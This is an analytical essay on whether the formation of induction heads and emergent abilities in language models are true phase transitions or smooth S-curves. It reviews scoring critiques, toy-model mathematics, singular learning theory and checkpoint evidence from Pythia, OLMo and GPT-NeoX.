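Many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined "emergent abilities", which large models show and smaller ones seem to lack entirely. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long and the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with model size. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the fifth power of the chance for one token. As the chance for one token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks on a graph like an ability suddenly appearing.

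Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice.

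This critique supports the exception reading by ruling out many other candidates for sudden learning. It does not rule out the induction transition, because the in-context learning score has no pass mark. The critique also assumes that the loss per token changes smoothly, and the loss bump calls that assumption into question.

It also concerns finished models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model. Even if every model changed suddenly during training, the finished models could still improve smoothly with size. The in-context learning scores that Olsson and colleagues reported follow this pattern.

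Later work has disputed how much the critique explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the rule for counting a jump. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall below the threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports benchmark gains that begin at a particular training loss, even when the scores are continuous.

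The most damaging reply is *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026). Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, one task per model, in 18,544 runs. In six of the tasks, the validation loss barely changed over a large range of compute budgets, then fell rapidly. Similar drops occurred within single runs. The scoring cannot explain these drops, because the loss is a continuous measure.

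The models learned intermediate results that they would need later, such as the carried digit in addition, while the loss was still flat. Removing the carry from a model trained on 16-bit addition cut its accuracy by about 41 percentage points. Naidu and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of tasks may hide sudden drops in loss by averaging across the tasks. But each of their models learned only one task, so the results don't show how many skills in ordinary text are learned this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

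### A slowdown that larger models soften

The average loss does contain another abrupt change, but it is a slowdown. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, plotted the loss against the number of training steps, with both on logarithmic scales. The loss first falls along one nearly straight line and then bends, fairly early, onto a much shallower one. They call this loss deceleration. After the bend, the loss at step *T* is approximately

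$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

where *t*_d is the step at which the two lines meet, *L*_d the loss there, and *r*_d the steepness of the second line. Mircea and colleagues trained the models with up to 472 million parameters themselves and took the two largest from OLMo, an openly documented family of language models.

| Model size | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Steepness afterwards |
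|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 |
| 1 billion (OLMo) | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 |

Larger models reach a lower loss before the bend and improve faster after it. After the bend, doubling the length of training lowers the loss by about 0.9% for the smallest model and about 3.6% for the largest.

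Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples. Early on, a weight change that helps with one token often helps with others, but later, gains on some tokens come with losses on others, so most of the change cancels out. Their measure of cancellation, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown. This alone cut overall progress tenfold, while smaller changes on individual tokens reduced it by only a further factor of 1.5. After the slowdown, gains and losses cancel less in larger models, probably because these models have more directions in which many tokens can improve together.

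The bend is still there at 7 billion parameters, so the figures support only a softer slowdown, not the conclusion that this transition fades with scale or that the induction transition might fade in the same way. The sharpness of the bend also depends on the slope before it, not just the steepness afterwards. The largest model is harder to compare because its bend came at step 4,600, before its 5,000-step learning-rate warm-up had finished.

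There is also little reason to extend the trend to induction. Loss falls faster for a short time during the bump, and the explanation of the slowdown based on conflicting examples does not involve induction heads. The bump and the slowdown could still overlap, since the curve flattens again once the bump is over. One-layer models would help to separate them because they form no induction heads. If their loss curve bends in the same way, something other than induction heads must cause the slowdown.

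The formula's accuracy is better evidence for the exception reading. A curve with a single bend predicts the final loss to within about 1% for models from 14 million to 7 billion parameters, which makes another lasting jump in the average loss later in training unlikely. But these models very probably formed induction heads too, and the fitted curve has no bump, so a smooth curve can evidently fit the average loss closely even when the model has gone through a sudden change.

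## The case that it is an S-curve and not a phase transition

Both readings so far treat the induction transition as a special kind of event and disagree only about how many others there are. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement doubted that it is special. The commenter wrote that S-shaped loss curves are common and that the formation of induction heads probably produces them in at least some networks. But a phase transition in physics involves a change in the minima of some energy, and the commenter thought induction heads probably form for a different reason. A more likely cause, in the commenter's view, was an effect known from simple models, where several parts of a network have to be in place before any is much use.

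One can accept the measurements and still call the change an S-curve rather than a phase transition. The distinction matters for large models because a phase transition, in the physicist's sense, gets sharper as the system grows, so one might expect it to persist in bigger networks. An S-curve would not necessarily sharpen or persist with scale.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In its loosest sense, "phase transition" means any fast change in a measured curve, whatever its cause. The induction transition in small models clearly qualifies, since the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues measured rises steeply and then stays flat.

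*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two stricter meanings of "phase transition". In a dynamical transition, the weights pass close to one critical point during training and later close to another, without coming near a third in between. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss has no slope in any direction, so training slows near it. The loss curve therefore often has two plateaus with a drop between them.

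In singular learning theory, a Bayesian transition occurs when an idealized learner's posterior, its probability distribution over possible weights, shifts to favor a different region of weights at some critical number of samples. This definition does not involve a training path. It is the closest of the three meanings to physics, because the negative logarithm of the posterior acts as an energy.

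Neither of the stricter kinds of phase transition implies the other. Chen and colleagues studied a toy model of superposition that stores six features in two dimensions by arranging them as the corners of a polygon. Their theory predicted that the posterior would move from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 samples, and sampling from the posterior showed the change between 600 and 700. But they never saw ordinary training go from a pentagon to a hexagon. This may be because the two shapes lie far apart in weight space or because a barrier of high loss separates them.

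Chen and colleagues conjecture that every dynamical transition in neural network training has a Bayesian transition "standing behind it". In their toy network, this seemed to hold for most of the transitions they observed, but the analysis was inconclusive for two. They did not test the conjecture on language models.

### How two dependent parts produce an S-curve

The effect that the reader had in mind shows up in a model with just two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product should equal 1. The loss is

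$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

Under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. If both start near zero, neither gives the other much reason to grow. Suppose that they start out equal, and write *x* for the product *ab*. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x\,(1-x), \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\,e^{-2t}}$$

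where *x*₀ is the starting value. This is the logistic curve, the standard example of an S-curve. The table compares two starting values with a model that has only one weight, starts at zero and has the loss ½(1 − *a*)².

| Model | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, *x*₀ = 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Two weights, *x*₀ = 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
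| One weight | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Starting 10,000 times closer to zero doubles the wait before the rise but leaves the rise itself unchanged. The single weight also takes 2.2 units of time to get from 10% to 90%, but it learns fastest at the beginning and has no plateau. The second weight adds a delay, and the rise looks sudden because so little happened before it.

Nothing in this model is discontinuous, but it goes through a dynamical transition. The point where both weights are zero and every pair of weights whose product is 1 are critical points. Training that starts near zero ends at a pair whose product is 1. The reader and Murfet agreed on this in the discussion under the announcement, so "S-curve" and "phase transition" conflict only if "phase transition" is meant in the Bayesian sense.

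The Bayesian answer for this model looks quite different. Suppose the learner has *n* noisy measurements of the target, with a noise variance of 1, and a prior that favors small weights through a penalty of γ(*a*² + *b*²)/2. If we ignore the random error in the average measurement, the most probable product *ab* is zero while *n* is below γ, and 1 − γ/*n* after that. With γ = 100, it is 0 at 100 samples, 0.09 at 110 and 0.5 at 200. Physicists call this change second-order because the product starts to grow at a definite point but doesn't jump. The same loss function therefore gives an S-curve in training time, but a curve with a kink instead of an S in the amount of data.

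### Why an induction circuit should behave this way

The two heads of an induction circuit depend on each other like *a* and *b*, so how much improving one lowers the loss depends on how developed the other is. The smeared-key experiment fits this account well. Building in the one-token shift is like starting *b* at 1, and the two-layer model then went through the transition earlier.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that the analogy is close, at least on an artificial task. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from ten-state Markov chains, then derived a much smaller model that learns the same way. Its two dominant parameters are δ, the strength of attention to the previous token, and β, the strength of the matching step in the second layer. In a rough calculation, the loss near the plateau depends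 only on the product βδ, which makes the plateau a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

A more careful calculation finds that the saddle is slightly tilted. In these sequences, the next state is a little more likely than chance to be the one that came just before the current state, so attending to the previous token helps slightly even without a matching head. There is a similar weak incentive for matching. Near the plateau, the two parameters grow at the rates

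$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

where *N* is the length of the sequence, *H*_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, and *I* and *F*₁ are constants that depend on the data. Both parameters therefore creep up steadily while the loss hardly moves. Once they are of order one, the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, makes the loss fall off what Gibson and colleagues describe as a cliff.

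They tested how the two parts depend on each other by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random one, which removes the direct incentive for δ. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, but δ now grew with the square of time, because it could grow only through its coupling to β. This is probably the best evidence that induction heads form as dependent parts of one circuit, and that the loss can drop abruptly while the underlying quantities change smoothly.

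Growth on the plateau is linear here, rather than exponential as in the two-weight model, and the wait depends mainly on the data and the sequence length rather than on the starting weights. Gibson and colleagues also report that their scaling law does not hold for the more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings that large language models normally use. The mechanism may well still operate in large models, but the formula for the waiting time should not be applied to them.

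*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, attributes the sharp change to the combined contributions of many heads. It cites experiments in which heads became induction-like gradually and their contributions largely added up. But addition alone can't produce a sharp change from gradual ones, because the sum of several rising curves can't be steeper, relative to its own height, than the steepest of them. Something nonlinear has to come between the heads and the measurement, such as the softmax or a score that counts only correct answers. The survey is still right that a sharp change in a score does not mean that any single head changed sharply.

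### What a logarithmic time axis does

Researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width. This makes a late S-curve look steeper than an early one that lasts equally long. In the two-weight model with *x*₀ = 10⁻⁴, the time at 90% is 1.6 times the time at 10%. With *x*₀ = 10⁻⁸, the rise comes later and the ratio is only 1.3, so the rise takes up half the width although it lasts exactly as long.

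A logarithmic axis can also create a plateau. The single weight's curve has no plateau on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis stretches the first tenth of a unit of time over several factors of ten. The curve then looks flat at first, rises, and flattens again, like an S.

A linear axis also makes the same transition look sharper in a longer run. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up a quarter of a 10-billion-token run, but less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run, where it would look like a vertical step. On a logarithmic axis, it has the same width in both, a factor of two. Comparing the sharpness of the transition across models therefore requires knowing when the rise began and how many tokens separate two fixed levels of a score.

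### Competing circuits

In a real network, other circuits may reduce the same loss as an induction circuit, and other pairs of heads may form the same circuit. According to two theories from 2026, this competition may itself produce sharp boundaries.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a class of tasks, a simplified transformer that starts in a particular low-dimensional set of weights stays there throughout training. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, this set has 28 dimensions, and learning concentrates on four of them. Three make up an induction head: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching, and one for reading out the result. The fourth stores a memorized association, such as "Alan" being followed by "Turing".

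The memorized association needs only one part, so the model learns it first. It then answers many of the queries that would otherwise have trained the induction head. If a share *f*_r of the tokens is too rare to memorize, and a share *f*_v of the common tokens has an unusual successor, the gradient that reaches the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

With both shares at 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the training signal it would otherwise have. The easier solution could therefore produce a plateau, without any role for an energy, by removing most of the training signal for the harder one. Repeating relevant pairs within a text has the opposite effect, strengthening the signal in proportion to the number of repeats.

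A model with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction circuit in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit training produced. The boundary between starting points that led to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and those that led to either of the others was very sharp. The boundary between the two circuits that share the first-layer head was not, apparently because those circuits reinforce each other. A large starting weight did not always favor the circuit it belonged to.

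Gibson and colleagues found a similar competition between induction and memorization. A network trained on fewer than about 94 different Markov chains memorized them, while one trained on more formed an induction head. Among 64 networks near that threshold that differed only in random seed, some formed the head early and the rest had not formed it by the end of training. Artificially slowing the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, which supports the idea that the outcome depends on which circuit develops faster.

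These boundaries are abrupt, but they separate different training runs rather than different moments in one run. A small difference at the start can determine the outcome of a smooth process. The boundaries also come from very small models, and the proof by Musat and colleagues assumes attention-only networks with fixed value maps and orthogonal embeddings, although they outline extensions. A large model has many more pairs of heads that could form the circuit. This might make induction more reliable, since at least one pair is likely to have a favorable start, but it might also blur the transition if different pairs form the circuit at different times. The theory does not establish which effect would be stronger.

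### The reply, and a phase transition in the strict sense

Murfet answered the objection by distinguishing the dynamical meaning of "phase transition" from the Bayesian one. He acknowledged that larger systems may show no clear plateau, citing induction heads as an example, but thought it could still be reasonable to describe the training path as dominated by critical points. He used singular learning theory to connect this to the Bayesian meaning. He argued that with enough samples, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian transition between two critical points is the requirement that the later one have the higher local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity introduced earlier. He granted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, but he was reasonably confident that they exist there.

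Results from the 3-million-parameter language model partly support this reply. The model's coefficient rose in the stage when induction heads formed, as it should if the argument is right, but fell in the stage before, so half of the circuit seems not to meet Murfet's condition. Neither result is decisive, because the checkpoints were probably not at critical points.

A stronger reply came in 2026, from a theory that derives a Bayesian transition for part of the circuit. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analyze a single layer with a single attention head. Its task is to output, at each position, the token that came just before, which is the job of a previous-token head. They average over all the weights and obtain a formula for the probability of each attention pattern given the training data. For ordinary softmax attention, the formula comes down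 to a single number, which one can write as *s* in

$$G = (1-s)\,U + s\,C$$

Here *G* is the attention pattern, *U* is equal attention to every position, and *C* is attention only to the preceding position. The value of *s* is close to 0 when the head averages over the context and close to 1 when it copies. Physicists call such a number an order parameter because its value distinguishes the phases.

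Two terms push *s* in opposite directions. The prior favors small weights and therefore uniform attention, while the data favor copying, more strongly as the number of training sequences grows. The energy has two minima, one with little copying and one with a lot. In the main experimental setting, they are equally deep at about 300 sequences. With more sequences, the high-copying minimum is deeper, and the most probable value of *s* jumps to it in a first-order transition, like the boiling of water.

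Lavie and colleagues checked the prediction by training ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences of 25 tokens each, with a vocabulary of five. The results from both training with the Adam optimizer and sampling directly from the posterior closely matched the theory, including the sudden drop in loss near 300 sequences.

They also removed the softmax, which gives linear attention. The head then began to average over the context in a second-order transition, and moved smoothly from averaging to copying as the dataset grew. This second change is a crossover, a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. It also lowers the loss noticeably, so a visible drop in loss is not enough to identify a phase transition. The time at which a circuit forms is not enough either. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives how that time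 grows with context length, but as Lavie and colleagues point out, a crossover would also have a definite timescale.

This result counts against the claim that the formation of such heads has nothing to do with the minima of an energy, though it shows a connection only for the copying step in this model. The setup also differs considerably from a large language model. The theory covers only the first half of the induction circuit, and Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding the second layer would change the type of transition. The training data directly specify what the head should copy, whereas a language model has to learn that copying helps predict the next token. The tokens are random and equally frequent, and the derivation assumes an extremely wide network and strong regularization.

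The horizontal axis also differs. Lavie and colleagues plot dataset size, training a new network to convergence on a fixed dataset of each size. The induction transition in a language model happens within a single run, as the model keeps seeing new text. A jump between the final results of separate runs does not show that a network changes abruptly during any one run.

This affects their conclusion about warning signs. They argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, so nobody could predict the onset of copying from observable quantities. That may be right if one looks only at fully trained networks as the dataset grows, but it seems too pessimistic for a single training run. Gibson and colleagues found that both parts of the circuit strengthen steadily during the plateau, and the heads in the 3-million-parameter model also showed early signs before induction appeared.

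### What evidence from large models can test

Public checkpoints of large models can show whether a measured curve changed quickly, if several of them fall inside the window. Even then, the term for the change can be ambiguous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that "the induction phase transition" could refer to two separate changes in attention, which came at very different times. Whether the later one was sharp or gradual depended on the training data and the architecture.

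Closely spaced checkpoints also make it possible to test the S-curve account. If a score *x*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, follows a logistic curve, then plotting ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) against training time gives a straight line. For induction, the line need not be exactly straight, but the previous-token and prefix-matching scores should already be growing while the in-context learning score is still flat. Each of the first two scores should also grow faster as the other rises. A score that stayed at its starting level and then jumped between two close checkpoints would be hard to explain as an S-curve. The measure of training time should account for the size of the weight updates as well as their number, because the learning rate often changes during this part of training.

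A dynamical transition is harder to demonstrate. A large model learns thousands of other things while its induction heads are forming, so its weights as a whole are never close to standing still. At most, the loss might be nearly flat in the few directions that make up the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the link between attention-head specialization and movement from saddle to saddle is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

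The checkpoints of one training run cannot establish a Bayesian transition, because they record a single path through training and the transition is a change in the posterior. Estimates of the local learning coefficient before and after the window could at least test Murfet's condition. A transition that was steeper in a 10-billion-parameter model than in a small one would fit either account. A true phase transition should sharpen as the system grows, but an S-curve also gets narrower relative to its waiting time when the starting signal is weaker.

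## How well the transition is documented from one billion to 66 billion parameters

To document the induction transition in a large model, researchers need checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they need to measure at least how strongly individual heads match prefixes and how much the model gains from a longer context. Head scores alone don't show that the model makes better use of its context, and a bump in the loss could have some other cause. Very few models with more than a billion parameters have both the checkpoints and the measurements, and the evidence quickly becomes scarcer above 3 billion.

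One checkpoint before the change and one after it are enough to show that it happened, but not how quickly.

### The original series, up to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues' larger models, which they call the "full-scale" series, are six transformers with 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The smallest has 4 layers and the largest 40. Only the last two have more than a billion parameters, but they are the best evidence that the signs of the transition appear together in models of that size, because the later studies each measured only one or two of those signs.

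At every checkpoint, the researchers scored the attention heads for prefix matching, copying and attention to the previous token. They also measured the loss on 10,000 texts, so each in-context learning score compares two averages over 10,000 tokens. If the loss on single tokens varies by about 3 nats, chance would typically move the score by about 0.04 nats, which is far too little to explain a rise of a quarter of a nat.

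Olsson and colleagues report that all six models went through the transition. The in-context learning score rose by about as much as in the small models, induction heads formed, and the paths of the per-token losses turned similarly. They also say the loss bump appears at every size, except in one-layer models.

Widely spaced checkpoints limit this evidence. The researchers saved these models at step 32, at each doubling up to step 131,072, and once or twice more near the end, for a total of 15 checkpoints per model, or 14 for the largest. Each of the first 2,048 steps used about 1.05 million tokens, so the checkpoints around the transition fall at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these is in the reported window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The small models, saved every 50 million tokens, would have about 50 checkpoints in a window of that width.

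Even that one checkpoint may not fall inside the window for the 2.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the two that matter most here. In both runs, the number of tokens per step increased at some point after step 2,048. If it doubled right away, the checkpoint at step 4,096 would come at about 6.4 billion tokens, and the whole window would fall between two checkpoints. In any case, the full-scale models' checkpoints are too far apart to locate the edges of the window as precisely as reported.

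These checkpoints still show the two plateaus well. Seven cover training up to 2.1 billion tokens, and at least five come after the window. If a score is low at all of the first group and high at all of the second, it clearly changed between them, early in training. Olsson and colleagues estimate that in large models the window comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

The snapshots don't show how the score rose between the plateaus. If it was still low at 2.1 billion tokens and had reached its final level at 4.3 billion, the rise took at most 2.2 billion tokens and may have taken a tenth of that. A smooth S-curve and an instantaneous jump would give the same points on the graph. Olsson and colleagues warn that having so few snapshots makes the shape of the curves harder to judge.

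The same spacing makes the loss bump hard to check from the saved weights. Each interval between checkpoints is twice as long as the one before, so if the loss fell by the same amount in two successive intervals, it fell half as fast in the second. The curve would visibly steepen only if the loss fell more than twice as much between 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens as between 1.1 and 2.1 billion, and a gentler bump would not show up. Researchers normally log the loss far more often than they save the weights, so a complete loss log could be a better test for the bump than the checkpoints.

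Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale series. Removing every head in turn takes much more compute as models grow, because a larger model has more heads and each test also takes more compute. They estimate that the total grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 10,000 times as much compute as the 13-million-parameter one. The causal evidence is therefore limited to small models, well below a billion parameters. For large models, they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most of the use of context as medium and correlational.

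The final in-context learning score hardly depends on model size, which makes the transition easier to detect in large models but no easier to interpret. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small models in the first ten tokens. The score measures only the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, which is about 0.4 nats for models of all sizes. Olsson and colleagues found only slight differences between sizes when they measured the improvement up to the 8,192nd token instead. They suggest that the same 0.4 nats may be harder to gain for a model that starts from a lower loss. The score therefore shows that a transition of about the usual size took place in the 13-billion-parameter model, but not whether induction heads contribute as much to in-context learning there as in a two-layer model.

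As with the small models, each of these six is a single run, and all were trained on the same text in the same order, at least up to step 2,048. The best check on whether the result depends on that text is a large model from a different laboratory, trained on different text.

### One billion parameters: Pythia and OLMo

The Pythia models come closest to providing that. Each has 154 public checkpoints rather than 15, but again only one falls within the window reported by Olsson and colleagues, and 141 come after it. The first eleven checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are at every thousandth step. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints around the window are at 0.5, 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens.

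In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu scored the heads of Pythia 1B at ten of these checkpoints. He built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears somewhere among filler tokens and A appears again at the end. For each head, he divided the attention from the final A to B by the average attention from the final A to the other positions. A head that does not respond to the pattern scores about 1, and Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it scored at least 50. Like the prefix-matching score, this ratio does not measure copying.

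The head that scored highest in the finished model, in the fifth of its 16 layers, had a ratio of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. Xu therefore estimates that the circuit formed at about 6 billion tokens. But none of the ten checkpoints in his main analysis fall between those two, so his estimate only reflects the first checkpoint he analyzed after the change.

A separate check in the same study narrows down the timing considerably. Xu also computed the ratio for randomly chosen target positions, at a different set of five checkpoints, to find out how high it can go by chance. At the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), the strongest head already had a ratio of 125, while only one in a hundred random targets exceeded about 1.5. Twenty heads were above that chance level. The number was 33 at 10.5 billion tokens and stayed between 33 and 43 for the rest of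 training.

Pythia 1B therefore seems to have formed its first strong induction heads between steps 512 and 1,000, an interval of about a billion tokens. By the end of that interval, the strongest head had reached about 70% of the highest ratio in the finished model. (One of the study's summary figures shows a third of the final circuit in place at 0.5 billion tokens. This conflicts with the statement elsewhere in the study that no head passed the threshold before 6 billion tokens on the main set of checkpoints, and it may be an error.) The interval is probably the narrowest available for the formation of induction heads in any billion-parameter model, but there is no checkpoint inside it, so the checkpoints can't show whether the change followed a logistic curve or was a jump.

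Xu also measured how many independent directions a head's output covers across the test sequences. For the same head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still attended less to the induction target than to an average position. So the head was changing considerably before it did any induction, as one would expect if the circuit builds up gradually. But this is weak evidence for a gradual build-up of induction in particular, because the number then fell to 13 before climbing to 48, and it rises whenever a head starts to do anything varied.

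The other two models in the study are less informative because their public checkpoints start later. The first checkpoint for OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is at 2 billion tokens, and the timing of its induction heads depends on the criterion. One of the three heads in the final circuit was already over the threshold at 2 billion tokens, and two were over it at 10 billion. The model first had three qualifying heads of any kind at 23 billion. Elsewhere, Xu says the function first appears at 10 billion tokens. The most likely interpretation is that the first head formed before or around the first checkpoint and others formed later, which looks less like a single event than the transition in the small models. However, with only three heads near a fixed threshold, small changes in a score can shift these timings by billions of tokens.

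OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. For each token, a routing mechanism selects 8 of the 64 feed-forward "experts" in each layer, so only about a billion parameters are active at a time. The model's first public checkpoint, after 5,000 steps and 20 billion tokens, already has at least five induction heads. The transition could have happened at any point before that, quickly or slowly.

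Xu did not train these models, and there is only one run of each. He did not measure the loss or the in-context learning score, so the study documents the heads in all three models but not the jump that is supposed to accompany them. The study also found that some of the early heads later lose their role, and that attention to the first token increases in a separate, later change. The formation dates show only when induction first appears.

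Ai2 has since published *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a set of checkpoints intended for this kind of work. They come from a rerun that started from the same initial weights as the official one-billion-parameter model, and they were saved every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) from step 0 to step 37,000. The set starts before training, so it certainly spans the transition. But if OLMo 2 1B formed its induction heads as early as Pythia 1B did, they would already be present in the second checkpoint, at step 1,000.

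### Pythia up to 12 billion parameters

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used all 154 Pythia checkpoints to test whether circuits found in finished models also exist earlier in training and at other sizes. It is the main source on induction heads in Pythia models above one billion parameters, although it measured them somewhat indirectly.

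Tigges and colleagues chose four simple tasks, and induction heads help with two of them. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In the indirect-object task, it reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between heads and MLPs, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. They then scored the circuit's heads for induction, summed the scores, and rescaled the total to show how it developed over training.

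Tigges and colleagues studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. The heads that carry out the last step of the indirect-object task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, again with little difference between sizes. Tigges and colleagues describe the induction-head result as a replication of Olsson and colleagues.

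That is fair as far as the date goes, but the method may miss induction heads that form early. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model cannot yet do the task, are generally not meaningful. Such a circuit might leave out an induction head that had already formed, and the head's score would not count. The curves could therefore show the heads appearing only when the task becomes possible, which would make the change look later and more sudden than it was. The rescaling also removes any information about whether induction was stronger in the larger models. Scoring all the heads directly, as Xu did for Pythia 1B, avoids both problems.

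Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, because of the compute required. They report only how well these models did the tasks. On the greater-than task, all models above 160 million parameters learned at about the same rate. The study did not check whether the two largest use the same circuits as the smaller ones, but if they also use induction heads for this task, they probably formed them at about the same point in training.

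On the indirect-object task, however, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest followed a curve more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. Something in the larger models evidently developed more slowly, though not necessarily the induction heads, since the task also depends on several other kinds of heads. Still, what holds at 2.8 billion parameters may not hold at 12 billion.

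Filling this gap would take little compute. The checkpoints are public, and computing a prefix-matching score requires no training or circuit search. Running a 12-billion-parameter model on a hundred random sequences of 100 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a few seconds on an A100. The in-context learning score would take more, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations for 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, or perhaps 20 minutes per checkpoint. Five or six checkpoints would be enough to establish whether the jump and the heads appear together in the two largest models. They would not show the shape of the change, because nobody saved the weights between steps 512 and 1,000.

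Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, dated the transition in Pythia to about 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passed a fixed threshold. They were studying how the match between language models' predictions and human reading times improves early in training and then stops improving or gets worse. They suspected that this turning point coincides with the formation of specialized attention heads.

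They also confirmed that the in-context learning score improved after the prefix-matching scores rose, which links the heads to the jump in models other than those Olsson and colleagues trained. But the Pythia models in their detailed analyses have only 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the models they trained themselves have at most two layers. Their result supports the timing found by Tigges and colleagues and by Xu, but doesn't extend it to larger models.

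The Pythia results agree well with each other and somewhat less well with the original window. Tigges and colleagues and Aoyama and Wilcox, using different methods, found the first strong induction heads at or shortly after 2 billion tokens, and Xu's numbers for the one-billion-parameter model place them slightly before that. These figures are close to the 1 to 3 billion tokens reported for the original small models but earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion in the general account. Because the Pythia models come from different developers and were trained on different text, they make it much less likely that the transition in the original series was an accident of its training data.

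### Twenty billion parameters: a loss curve that begins late

Above 13 billion parameters, the evidence for the phase change itself comes mostly from loss curves and finished models. An informative case is GPT-NeoX-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, a thread about training the model, Stella Biderman (2022) explained why its loss curve showed none of the early structure that a well-known OpenAI plot had led her to expect.

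The OpenAI plot, which covers smaller models, shows two rapid changes, one just before 100 million tokens and one just before a billion. Biderman first logged GPT-NeoX-20B's loss at step 300, assuming that this was early enough to catch anything interesting. But each step used about 3.1 million tokens, so the model had already trained on nearly a billion, and both changes would have been over. By her account, the three-month run passed everything in that plot within two days.

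Biderman linked the early period to the work of Olsson and colleagues, which had just appeared, but said she had not looked into induction heads herself. Her thread can sometimes help explain why nobody noticed the transition in large models. It is a good explanation for the first rapid changes in the loss but a weaker one for induction, because the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would correspond to roughly steps 800 to 1,600 of her run, well after the log begins. If the transition came at the usual number of tokens, the bump should be in the recorded curve.

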